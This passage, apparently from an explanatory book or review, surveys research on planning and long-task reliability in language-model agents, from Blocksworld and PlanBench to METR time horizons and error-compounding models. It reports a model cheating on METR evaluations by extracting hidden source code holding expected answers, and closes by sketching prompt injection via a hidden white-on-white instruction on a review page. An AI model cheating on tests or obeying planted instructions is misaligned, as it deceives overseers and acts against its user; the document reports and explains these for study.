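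A ReAct agent chooses one step at a time. Its written thoughts can look ahead, and it can change course after a disappointing result, but the harness doesn't simulate actions or compare them. Each AutoGPT reply included plan-like text in a "plan" field, but the harness never compared that text with the command, and the model wrote a new plan in its next reply.

BabyAGI, which Yohei Nakajima released in spring 2023, keeps its plan as a list of tasks. The user enters an objective and a first task. One model call carries out the task at the top of the list, another adds new tasks based on the result, and a third reorders the list before the cycle repeats. The list can easily grow faster than the agent works through it. If every completed task suggests two more, a list that starts with one task has 21 after 20 rounds. The list also doesn't record the tasks' preconditions or effects, so the model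 can only order them by what sounds sensible.

### A dead end with three blocks

Blocksworld is a classic test problem in which a robot hand rearranges blocks on a table. It can hold one block at a time and can't move a block that has another on top. Suppose C is on A, B stands alone, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C:

```text
Start          Goal

                A
C               B
A   B           C
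```

An agent that chooses one step at a time might follow the rule of always making the move that satisfies the most parts of the goal and never undoing a part already achieved. It can't move A, which is under C, but it can put B on C, which satisfies half the goal. Now the blocks form a single tower with B at the top and A at the bottom. The agent can move only B, and that would undo the half already achieved, so it is stuck. If the rule allowed it to take B off again, it would be back at the start and would put B on C again.

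A search program works out the result of all three possible first moves, then what could follow each of them. Moving C to the table satisfies no part of the goal, but it allows the program to put B on C and then A on B. Three blocks have only 13 possible arrangements, so the program could examine every one. Larger problems grow quickly. If three moves are possible at every point, the number of sequences of up to 20 moves is

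1 + 3 + 3² + … + 3²⁰ = (3²¹ − 1) / 2 ≈ 5.2 billion

Planning programs therefore skip arrangements they have already seen and use estimates of the remaining distance to try promising moves first.

In Blocksworld the robot hand can always reverse a move, so a bad step only wastes time, but an agent that pays for a non-refundable hotel before checking the flights may not be able to recover.

### PlanBench and the disguised blocks

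*PlanBench* (Valmeekam, Olmo and colleagues, 2022), the best-known early test of planning in language models, contains 600 Blocksworld problems written in plain English. A later version of the paper added results for GPT-4. Each prompt explained the rules, showed one solved example and asked for a plan for a new problem. Software then executed the plan step by step to check that every action was possible and that the last one reached the goal.

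GPT-4 solved 34.3 percent of the problems. Plans counted as correct even if they were longer than necessary. In one problem, the hand had to remove a yellow block from an orange one, then put the orange block on a red one. Four actions were enough, but GPT-4 used six because it also unnecessarily took the red block off a blue one.

In another part of PlanBench, the model had to describe the result of applying a given series of legal actions to a starting arrangement. GPT-4 got this right in 31.8 percent of cases. Searching for a plan depends on predicting what actions will do, so a model that is wrong this often can't search reliably.

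PlanBench also has versions that give actions and facts misleading names. *Pick up* becomes "attack", *unstack* becomes "feast", and *put down* becomes "succumb". *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) reproduces wording in which attacking an object makes "Pain" true and "Province" false. A planning program would find the same plans under the new names, but GPT-4's score fell from 34.3 to 4.3 percent.

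### The argument that language models cannot plan

Subbarao Kambhampati, a planning researcher at Arizona State University and a co-author of PlanBench, built a general argument on results like these. It appears in its fullest form in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024), and runs roughly as follows:

1. A plan requires knowledge of what actions need and change. It also requires fitting the actions together so that none of them spoils another.
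2. Language models have absorbed a great deal of the knowledge. But they spend the same computation on each token however hard the problem is, whereas a search takes longer on harder problems.
3. A planner's results don't depend on what the actions are called. Language models do much worse when the names change, which suggests that they retrieve plans resembling ones in their training text.
4. Language models are also unreliable at checking plans, so asking them to review their own work doesn't solve the problem.
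5. A language model can therefore propose plans, but something else has to verify them.

Models that can solve planning problems may fail when the names in those problems are disguised. Given no example, Claude 3 Opus, the best of six models, solved 59.3 percent of the ordinary problems but none of the disguised ones. *Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) describes a model with extra training on planning problems that also scored zero on a disguised version. It kept using the original Blocksworld actions, even when the prompt supplied the first step under its new name.

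Kambhampati and colleagues also offered explanations for the impressive demonstrations. In some, such as a wedding plan, nobody intended to carry out the plan. In others, a person kept correcting the model, or the parts of the task hardly interfered with one another. They put ALFWorld, the household game in which ReAct had done well, in this last group. They attribute the enthusiasm for agents such as AutoGPT and LangChain to confusing "acting" with "planning". Software that lets a model call a service doesn't ensure that a series of calls will achieve anything.

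The proposed LLM-Modulo design puts a language model in a loop with external checkers. If the model's first plan for the three blocks begins by picking up A, a checker with a formal description of Blocksworld executes the plan, finds that C is still on A, and reports the error. The harness adds the report to the next prompt, and the model generates another plan. The loop ends when all the checkers for firm requirements accept the plan, or after a set number of rounds. Other checkers, which may themselves be language models, can evaluate matters of taste.

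Any plan that passes the checkers is correct according to their description of the world, but the model may never propose a correct one. With a standard plan validator as the checker, the success rate rose to 82 percent in Blocksworld within 15 rounds, and to 70 percent in a package-delivery problem. In disguised Blocksworld it reached only about 10 percent, because the model rarely proposed a plausible plan.

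The drop with disguised names shows that models rely on familiar words, but it doesn't prove that they only retrieve old plans. Misleading names also make the rules harder to follow, and might confuse a person too. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) replaced a growing share of the names in 40 Blocksworld problems with meaningless ones, without changing the difficulty of the underlying problems. Qwen 2.5-72B, a model from 2024, solved 67.5 percent with the normal names, 47.5 percent with half of them replaced and 40.0 percent with all replaced. The sample is small, but a model that could only recognize familiar wording should have done much worse than 40 percent.

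### What reasoning models changed

The premise about computation applies to a model that answers immediately. A reasoning model first writes out its reasoning at length, so it can use more tokens on a harder problem. Developers use reinforcement learning to train such models to reach correct answers.

A model that writes out more reasoning is not necessarily searching through possible plans. According to *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024), the amount of reasoning that OpenAI's o1-preview wrote for Blocksworld problems didn't correspond to the number of states a search would have to examine.

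Later reasoning models can nevertheless solve much harder problems than those in PlanBench. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, generated 360 new tasks in eight domains from an international planning competition. PlanBench's Blocksworld problems have at most five blocks, while these have up to 477. The models had no tools, and a validator checked every plan. The classical planners had 30 minutes per task. The table gives the number of tasks solved:

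| System | Ordinary names | Random names |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu, a competition-winning planner | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA, a widely used planner | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

In its working, Gemini often recognized Blocksworld and three other domains despite the random names, so familiarity may have helped there. It never recognized the other four, yet it lost only seven tasks across them.

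These results refute the claim that language models can't produce executable plans on their own, but they are weaker evidence that the models search among possible plans. In Blocksworld, Gemini often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, so the model doesn't have to compare alternatives, though the plan may be longer than necessary. In Sokoban, where a box pushed into a corner can never come out, Gemini solved 15 of the 45 tasks and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 22.

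The argument for external checking also still holds. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and without the validator a user would have needed another way to find the bad plans. Classical planners also used far less computing power and, according to Corrêa and colleagues, still have a decisive advantage in finding the shortest plan.

An agent that carries out its plan can also observe whether each action worked. *Benchmark for Planning and Control with Large Language Model Agents* (2025) tested OpenAI's o3 with tools for controlling a simulated Blocksworld. The agent completed 60 to 80 percent of the solvable scenarios, depending on the category, and identified all the unsolvable ones.

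### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee and colleagues at Apple renewed the argument over reasoning models with *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make harder by adding pieces, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Ordinary models did as well as reasoning models on easy versions, reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both failed completely on hard ones. As the puzzles approached the difficulty at which the reasoning models failed, those models wrote out less reasoning, although they had tokens to spare. Including the solution method in the prompt didn't prevent the failure.

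Alex Lawsen replied within days in a short paper that listed the AI model Claude Opus as co-author. The shortest Tower of Hanoi solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 moves for 10 discs and 32,767 for 15, so the largest versions required more text than the models could produce. Another puzzle, about ferrying pairs of people across a river, has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat for three, but the test counted these cases as failures. When Lawsen asked for a program to print the Tower of Hanoi moves instead of a full list of them, the models could write one. He later described the paper as a joke that had got out of hand and acknowledged mistakes in it, but he was right about the impossible river puzzles.

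Lawsen's objections don't explain why models wrote less working even when they had room to write more. But the Tower of Hanoi is a poor test of planning. A simple known method solves it for any number of discs, so it mainly tests whether a model can carry out a long procedure without a mistake. Corrêa and colleagues later got valid plans of several hundred steps from several models, and one of 1,729 steps from GPT-5, so the collapse didn't reflect a general limit on plan length. An agent that can run code also has less reason to write out thousands of moves.

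### Planning a trip

Unlike puzzles, travel requests leave many of the rules unstated. *TravelPlanner* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested agents on 1,225 requests for trips of three, five or seven days. The agents had six search tools and about four million records of flights, hotels, restaurants and other details. A plan had to satisfy the user's stated requirements, such as a budget or a type of room, and eight common-sense ones, such as not using the same restaurant twice. For every request, a person had found at least one plan that met all the requirements, taking 12 minutes on average.

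GPT-4-Turbo in a ReAct loop produced a plan for 93.1 percent of the 1,000 test requests, but only 0.6 percent of its plans met every requirement. None of the other four models produced a plan that did. The agents gathered too little information. For a three-day trip, GPT-4-Turbo's notes contained an average of 0.7 flight searches, compared with 2.0 in the human plans.

Giving the model all the information in advance raised its success rate only to 4.4 percent. These plans met 80.6 percent of individual common-sense requirements, but only 15.2 percent of plans met all eight. Budgets and minimum hotel stays were particularly difficult because they depend on the whole trip. An agent can choose hotels and flights that each look reasonable but together exceed the budget.

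Reasoning models improved on this but didn't solve it. In *Planner-R1* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), o3 succeeded on 11.3 percent of the test requests and GPT-5 on 21.2 percent. Reinforcement learning with only 180 training requests raised Qwen3-32B from 0.6 to 56.9 percent. The smaller Qwen3-8B rose from zero to 56.4 percent when it received partial credit for each requirement it met. When only perfect plans earned a reward, its training failed in all five runs, presumably because the model succeeded too rarely to learn anything.

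The highest scores came from systems that gave the model less to do at once. *TriFlow* (2025) describes a system that divides the work into retrieving information, planning and checking. With GPT-4o, an older model than GPT-5, it solved 91.1 percent of TravelPlanner's 180 validation requests. Earlier, Kambhampati and colleagues added LLM-Modulo's checkers to GPT-3.5 and raised its success rate about sixfold, though from less than 1 percent.

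Another approach leaves the search to a conventional program. In *Large Language Models Can Solve Real-World Planning Rigorously with Formal Verification Tools* (2024), a language model turns the request into code for Z3, a solver that looks for values satisfying a set of logical conditions. Zhu and colleagues put the method's success rate at 93.9 percent, while Albayaydh and colleagues put it at about 65 percent. Both figures are much higher than the success rate of GPT-5 alone.

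When an agent hands a planning problem to a solver, the agent as a whole searches for a plan, even though the model doesn't. A traveler has no reason to care which part found the itinerary. However, the method still depends on the model translating the request correctly. If the model leaves out the condition that a child needs a bed, the solver will return a plan that meets every condition it was given but may not include the bed.

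### PlanBench-XL: losing the path

All these tests show the agent which actions it can take. In a large organization, an agent may have to find its tools as it goes, and some may not work. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, June 2026) tested ten models under these conditions. The benchmark has 327 online retail tasks and 1,665 tools, and each search shows the agent at most 30 tools.

In a simplified, invented example, a customer asks about a refund and gives only a name and a product. One tool finds the customer number from the name. A second finds the order from the customer number and the product, a third finds the return from the order, and a fourth gives the refund's status. The agent has to work out these intermediate steps itself. The real tasks require at least five different calls, and the agent has up to 100 turns.

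If K is the set of facts the agent has obtained and O is the output of a working tool, the set after the call is

K′ = K ∪ O

Tool calls in the benchmark have no counterpart to the delete list of a STRIPS operator. A pointless call uses up a turn but doesn't remove anything the agent has already found. The benchmark therefore has no dead ends like those in Sokoban, and an agent that makes a wrong call can usually continue from the last useful fact.

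Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 77.1 percent of the tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Flash 63.1 percent and GPT-5.4 51.9 percent. Successful models more often searched backward, looking for tools that could produce the fact they needed. Across the ten models, the share of backward searches correlated with accuracy at 0.80. Llama-3.1-8B made over 16 forward searches for every backward one and solved no tasks. The correlation doesn't prove that searching backward caused the success, since stronger models differ in many other ways.

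Liu and colleagues examined in detail the failures of two proprietary models, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and two open models, Llama-3.3-70B and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They counted a call as progress if it produced a new fact that at least one valid path needed. Most often, the agent made some progress, then made an unproductive call and never made progress again. This pattern accounted for 72.4 percent of GPT-5.4's failures and 71.3 percent of Gemini 3.5 Flash's. In only 3.0 percent of all failures, the agent got back onto a valid path but still failed later.

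Before 78.0 percent of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found at least one tool that would have helped, but it tended to choose something from its latest searches instead. Forgetting was only part of the problem. After the agent had gone astray, a helpful tool appeared again in recent search results in 42.5 percent of cases, and agents often still failed to use it.

In a harder version, Liu and colleagues replaced some of the necessary tools but always left at least one valid path. Some replacements returned an error message, and others had a similar name but did a different job. The most harmful kind returned a false value without warning, such as a refund status of "tuna".

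When only one path was left, GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 51.9 percent to around 30 percent, and to 11.4 percent when that path was the longest. Agents were rarely misled by tools that did a different job, and they never passed an error message to another tool as if it were data. But they passed on the false values in 42.2 percent of cases, and GPT-5.4 did so in 55.9 percent. The later calls could then be valid in form but based on a made-up fact.

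When an agent was about to stop with a wrong answer, the harness prompted it to keep exploring, up to five times. For most models, this raised accuracy by less than five percentage points.

The models also ended their failed runs in different ways. Even with all the tools working, GPT-5.4 said it couldn't find the answer in 77.3 percent of its failures, excluding formatting errors, although the prompt stated that every task had a solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash usually gave a wrong value, and Gemini 3.5 Flash usually kept searching until the run ended. A user can respond when an agent reports that it failed, but may act on a wrong answer, such as an incorrect refund status, without finding out.

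### Which kind of shallowness is left

When a problem states all its rules, the strongest models now often produce valid plans rather than text that only resembles a plan. This holds even for plans of several hundred steps, whether the models find them by search or by following a good procedure. Many agents still choose only the next step when something unexpected happens. In PlanBench-XL, GPT-5.4 could begin a valid path, but after a wrong call it tended to pick from whatever it had found last instead of working out a new route. It is uncertain how far this applies to the very best agents, because Liu and colleagues didn't include their top scorer, Gemini 3.1 Pro, in the analysis of failures, and several companies have released newer models since.

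Strong agents also produce plans that are consistent but incomplete. *TREK* (Qi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested 15 models on trip planning in July 2026. GPT-5.6 did best, producing a fully acceptable plan for 46.2 percent of the 533 solvable requests, while the median model did so for 6.6 percent. Weaker models often scheduled journeys that nobody could complete in the time available, and GPT-5.6 did this in 13.3 percent of cases. GPT-5.6 met each of the other requirements, including the budget, at least as reliably as the travel-time requirement.

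The exception was needs the traveler hadn't spelled out. A request might mention children or a disability without listing the facilities the hotel should have. A human travel agent would probably ask about them. GPT-5.6 provided for such needs in only 46.3 percent of the cases where they applied. The benchmark uses a fixed list of facilities for each kind of traveler, so some of these failures may reflect a different but reasonable view of what a family needs.

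## How errors accumulate over a long task

A good plan doesn't guarantee a good result, because the agent still has to carry it out without a serious mistake. The longer the task, the more chances there are to make one. If each of n steps succeeds with probability p and the agent never repairs a mistake, the whole task succeeds with probability

p × p × … × p = pⁿ

If an agent has a 95 percent chance of getting each step right, independent of the other steps, its chance of getting 20 steps in a row right is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 percent. For 100 steps, the chance is 0.6 percent. An agent can therefore be right at nearly every step and still fail most long tasks.

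### What the argument assumes

The calculation treats all steps as equally hard. In the laptop task, sending a search phrase is easy, while working out from a long review which machines qualify is harder. Suppose 19 of the 20 steps succeed 99 percent of the time and the other succeeds only 19 percent of the time. The average success rate per step is still 95 percent, but the task succeeds only 16 percent of the time, and improving the easy steps would hardly help. Some steps also matter less than others. A search that finds nothing wastes time but doesn't put a wrong price in the table.

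Multiplying the probabilities also assumes that the steps are independent, but mistakes in the same run often have a common cause. For example, an agent might misread the request in 5 percent of its runs and get every step of those runs wrong, but make no other mistakes. Each step would then succeed 95 percent of the time, and so would the whole task, however long it is. When mistakes cluster like this, pⁿ underestimates the chance of success.

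The assumption that the agent never repairs a mistake usually matters most. A programming agent that runs its code and sees a test fail can correct the code and continue. Let r be the repair rate, the share of mistakes that the agent puts right before they do any harm. A step then fails for good with probability (1 − p)(1 − r), and the task succeeds with probability

(1 − (1 − p)(1 − r))ⁿ

With p = 0.95 and r = 0.8, only 1 percent of steps fail for good, and a 20-step task succeeds 82 percent of the time instead of 36. The table keeps p at 0.95 and changes only the repair rate:

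| Repair rate | Steps that fail for good | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 0.5 | 2.5% | 60% | 8% |
| 0.8 | 1% | 82% | 37% |
| 0.95 | 0.25% | 95% | 78% |

An agent that makes a mistake at one step in 20 but repairs 80% of its mistakes does as well as one that makes a mistake at one step in 100 and repairs none. Raising the repair rate from 80% to 90% halves the number of unrepaired mistakes, just as making half as many mistakes would.

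An agent can repair only the mistakes it notices. If it notices a share d of its mistakes and can fix a share f of those, its repair rate is r = d × f, which cannot exceed d. An agent that notices only 30 percent of its mistakes, but can fix all of those, completes 49 percent of 20-step tasks.

False alarms can make checking add more errors than it removes. Suppose the agent repairs 80 percent of its mistakes but also "corrects" 5 percent of its right steps into wrong ones. The chance that a step ends up wrong is then 0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95 × 0.05, or 5.75 percent, compared with 5 percent without checking. The 20-step task then succeeds 31 percent of the time. Some mistakes, such as an email sent to the wrong person, can't be undone even if the agent notices them at once.

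### Do models notice their own mistakes?

Reflexion, which Noah Shinn and colleagues introduced in 2023, was an early method for making agents learn from failure. After a failed attempt, the model writes a critique, which the harness stores and adds to the prompt for the next attempt. The model's weights stay the same, as Albayaydh and colleagues note. The method improved results in the household game ALFWorld and on programming problems. But the agent had help detecting failures, because the game or a simple rule signaled them and it could run tests on its programs. It could also start the task over, which an agent can't do once it has made a payment.

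Jie Huang and colleagues tested whether GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could correct their own reasoning without outside feedback in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023). The models answered reasoning questions, looked for problems in their answers, and then answered again. The second answers were generally no better and often worse, because the models changed right answers to wrong ones. Some earlier studies had reported gains from self-correction, but they had used the known answer to decide when the model should stop revising, and an agent working alone doesn't have that answer.

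A mistake can also make later ones more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025), Akshit Sinha and colleagues gave models both the plan and the facts they needed, so they only had to look up numbers and keep a running total. The more errors the researchers planted in the record of earlier steps, the more often the models got the next step wrong. Larger models had the same problem. AutoGPT's loops were similar, except that it repeated the same actions rather than making more mistakes in general.

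This effect makes no difference to an agent that never repairs its mistakes, since the first one has already ruined the task. It matters for agents that could recover, because they have to find the error while its presence in the record makes further errors more likely. Reasoning models largely avoided the effect in the same study, so by 2025 it was already less of a problem for the kind of model that now runs most agents.

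Agents have also become better at reacting to visible failures. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared failed runs by a GPT-4 agent from late 2023 with those of a newer model. The newer agent was much more likely to adapt after a mistake instead of repeating the failed action. But agents still had trouble when they got no clear feedback or had to seek out information.

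More recent studies also suggest that agents struggle to notice their own mistakes. Albayaydh and colleagues describe research from 2026 on a "no-recovery bottleneck", in which an agent that has accepted a wrong intermediate result deep into a task can rarely detect it and go back. In another study they review, ten leading agents made several attempts at a task, but the extra attempts didn't reliably help, partly because the agents couldn't tell which one had succeeded. In PlanBench-XL, agents often passed on false values but never error messages. A plausible wrong number is harder for an agent to notice than a failed test or an error message.

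### METR's time horizon

Error rates per step are hard to measure in real work because people can divide the same task into steps in many ways. METR instead measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. An agent's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, usually 50 percent.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times as the length of each one. Where it lacks reliable times, it uses estimates. The agent then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve to the results:

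P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

t is the time a human takes to complete the task, h is the 50 percent horizon, and β controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula gives a success probability of one half when t = h.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, and agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster. The people METR hires have little background on each task, so their times are closer to those of a new employee than an experienced one. Most tasks are also well specified, and software can grade the results. A two-hour horizon therefore does not show that an agent can do any two hours of an experienced employee's work. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems wouldn't count as a 1,000-hour task, because the problems don't depend on one another.

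Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best model they tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached 59 minutes in early 2025. In August, GPT-5 reached 2 hours and 17 minutes. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, put the doubling time at about 185 days for 2024 and 135 days for 2025 in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025).

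By 2026, agents were becoming too capable for the tests to measure well. METR's January 2026 update increased the number of tasks that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Even so, METR noted in March 2026 that none of the roughly 230 tasks took more than 30 hours, and that the true horizon could often be half or twice the estimate. In May, METR warned that it considers any estimate above 16 hours unreliable.

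Cheating made it hard to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon. In its June 2026 evaluation, METR found that the model cheated more often than any other public model it had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the horizon was about 11 hours if METR counted the cheating runs as failures, 71 hours if it excluded them, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR didn't consider any of these figures robust.

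On 20 November 2026, METR published new measurements on much longer tasks in Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) relays METR's main findings that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If a working week is 40 hours, the new horizon is about 40 times that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though METR used different tasks.

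The update also included work that software can't easily grade. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. A long time horizon on programming tasks is therefore weak evidence of how models will perform on long tasks that depend on judgment.

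The trend is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), by the LessWrong user ErnestScribbler, allowed for uncertainty in human completion times, including attempts in which people failed. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. But a consistent error in the human times, as large as the typical difference between people, could make a horizon wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

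### The half-life model

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, connected METR's results to the compounding argument in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025). He suggested that an agent is equally likely to fail in each minute a human would need for the task, however far it has already got. Radioactive atoms decay in the same way. In survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies when things fail, this pattern is called a constant hazard rate.

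Let S(t) be the chance of completing a task of t minutes. With a constant hazard rate, a task of a + b minutes is equivalent to a task of a minutes followed by one of b minutes, so

S(a + b) = S(a) × S(b)

The curves that satisfy this are exponential. If h is the length at which the agent succeeds half the time, the formula is

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

The half-life model is pⁿ with minutes as the steps. A one-hour half-life corresponds to a 98.9 percent chance of getting through each minute, since 0.989⁶⁰ is about one half. Under the same model, an agent that can do a day's work half the time has only a 25 percent chance of doing two days' work, because it would have to succeed on both days.

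To find the longest task that an agent completes with probability q, solve the formula for t:

t = h × log₂(1/q)

A one-hour horizon at 50 percent then means 19 minutes at 80 percent, 9 minutes at 90 percent and 52 seconds at 99 percent. A user who needs 99 percent reliability can therefore give the agent tasks only about one seventieth as long as the 50 percent horizon. Ord calculated that, if horizons doubled every seven months, the 99 percent horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50 percent horizon did. With the 3.6-month doubling time of late 2026, the gap would be just under two years.

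### How well the model fits

Ord fitted his half-life curves to METR's charts and judged by eye that they matched the data about as well as METR's own curves, with one fewer adjustable parameter. But the half-life model predicts longer 80 percent horizons than those measured. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it predicts 19 minutes, and METR measured 15. For GPT-5, it predicts 44 minutes, but a LessWrong user reported a measured figure of 25 in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025). Kwa and colleagues found that 80 percent horizons were typically four to six times shorter than 50 percent horizons, whereas the half-life model predicts a factor of 3.1.

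Hamilton (2026) tried a more flexible model, the Weibull curve, in a blog post of January 2026. It can be written as

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the hazard rate falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the beginning is less likely to fail later. When k is above 1, the rate rises. If one horizon is four to six times as long as the other, k is between about 0.8 and 0.6. Hamilton's estimates for leading models were also between 0.6 and 0.9, and k was below 1 for every model he tested.

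This persuaded Ord to stop assuming a constant hazard rate. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he concluded that agents do better on very long tasks than his model predicted, and worse on short ones. The following table compares the curves for an agent with a one-hour horizon at 50 percent, using β = 1 for METR's curve.

| | Half-life | Weibull, k = 0.6 | METR's curve |
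|---|---|---|---|
| Longest task at 80% | 19 minutes | 9 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Longest task at 99% | 52 seconds | 3 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Success on a 4-hour task | 6% | 20% | 20% |
| Success on an 8-hour task | 0.4% | 9% | 11% |

The Weibull curve and METR's curve fit the data about equally well, with each fitting better on seven of the 14 models Hamilton compared. Yet they differ by a factor of 12 at 99 percent reliability in this example. METR doesn't publish 99 percent horizons because it would need many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could distort the result. The half-life model is therefore a useful rule of thumb near the 50 percent horizon, but it shouldn't be used to predict near-perfect reliability.

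The time a task takes a person is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for an agent. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed results from 26 AI models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks were about equally hard for them. Under the half-life model, by contrast, an agent with a one-hour horizon should succeed on 98 percent of two-minute tasks and 71 percent of 30-minute tasks. Above 30 minutes, difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of task time, so going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours.

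### Easy and hard tasks

Even a good fit to METR's data wouldn't show what happens during a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 20 minutes on half of all tasks and three hours on the other half. Averaged over both kinds, it completes 46 percent of one-hour tasks and 32 percent of two-hour tasks. With a single constant hazard rate, the second figure would be 0.46², or 21 percent. The hazard rate is constant within each task, and seems to fall in the averages only because nearly all the successes on longer tasks come from the easier kind.

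METR's results suggest that an agent's chance of success varies widely from task to task. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3 percent of the time.

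Ord had raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper. It also complicates comparisons with people. Hamilton estimated a k of 0.37 for the human participants and suggested that people are better at correcting their errors. This could be true, but the human results combine people of different ability, which would lower k even if nobody corrected any errors.

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett et al., 2026) tested agents on bookkeeping tasks with different spending limits. Agents scored higher when the limit was raised, but under any one limit, they scored lower on the tasks where they used more tokens. This is probably because difficult tasks take longer, so a link between long runs and failure doesn't prove that the length caused the failure.

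Zhao (2026) showed in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that if β is below 1, the same METR curve can come from tasks in which the hazard rate falls, stays constant or rises. Repeated attempts at the same task provide more information, because they separate tasks that are always hard from tasks that agents fail at random. Zhao used these attempts to reanalyze METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard rate and some evidence of a rising one for several leading models. But this reading assumes that the first part of a long task is as easy as a short task of the same kind.

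### Does failure grow faster than task length?

Albayaydh and colleagues conclude in their July 2026 review that failure "compounds non-linearly with task length". It also does so in the half-life model, where doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. They also make the stronger claim that the chance of a long run staying error-free "falls off faster than a constant-hazard model would predict".

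The METR figures cited in the review don't support the stronger claim. According to the review, the models of early 2025 succeeded almost every time on tasks of under four minutes and less than 10 percent of the time on tasks of over four hours. A constant hazard rate with a one-hour half-life gives about the same success rates, 95 percent at four minutes and 6 percent at four hours. In Hamilton's fits, success on long tasks even fell more slowly than the half-life model predicts, which is evidence against the stronger claim.

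On the TravelPlanner benchmark, GPT-4-Turbo was given all the information it needed and met 80.6 percent of the common-sense requirements, but only 15.2 percent of its plans met all eight. If the eight requirements were independent and equally hard, 0.806⁸, or 17.8 percent, of plans would have met them all, so multiplying the individual success rates accounts for nearly the entire drop.

Zhao's own experiments provide better evidence for the claim. He gave Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, a starting number and two lists, and asked it to repeatedly multiply by the next number on one list and add the next number on the other. Some chains had 24 steps and others had 48, but the first 24 were identical. The model completed those 24 correctly in 697 of 800 runs when they were the whole task, but only 573 of 800 when another 24 followed.

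In a second experiment, among runs that were correct through step 18, the model failed somewhere in steps 19 to 24 in 1.8 percent when the task ended at step 24 and in 13.4 percent when it continued to step 48. With a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and tasks of 48 and 96 steps, success on the steps they shared was 31.5 percentage points lower in the longer task. The same step can therefore become harder just because it belongs to a longer task, whereas pⁿ assumes its chance of success is fixed.

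Most of the effect on Qwen3-8B came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, although they added only 144 tokens. For at least some chains, the 48-step runs also went wrong faster in their second half, as expected if Albayaydh and colleagues' claim is correct. Still, these were arithmetic exercises for two fairly small models, with no tools and no feedback from an environment. It is unknown whether long agent tasks get harder in the same way, because each of METR's tasks has only one length.

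Zhao also gave the model steps 25 to 48 as a new task, starting from the correct value at step 24. Its error rate fell back to about that of a short task. An agent's harness could divide long tasks in the same way and start each part with a clean prompt, but it would first need a way to check that the value it passes on is correct.

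## Agents that obey what they read

Starting each part of a long task with a clean prompt can keep an agent's earlier mistakes out of the later parts, but the agent still has to read new text written by other people. A review page in the laptop task, for example, could have contained an instruction to AI agents, written in white on a white background, to list the Cedar 13 at 749 dollars. A person wouldn't have seen it, but AutoGPT might have put the false price in the table.

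Prompt injection occurs when an agent obeys text in a web page, file or message as an instruction instead of treating it as data. An outsider uses it to make the agent act against its user. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, distinguishes it from jailbreaking, in which people try to trick a model directly into doing something embarrassing.

### One stream of text

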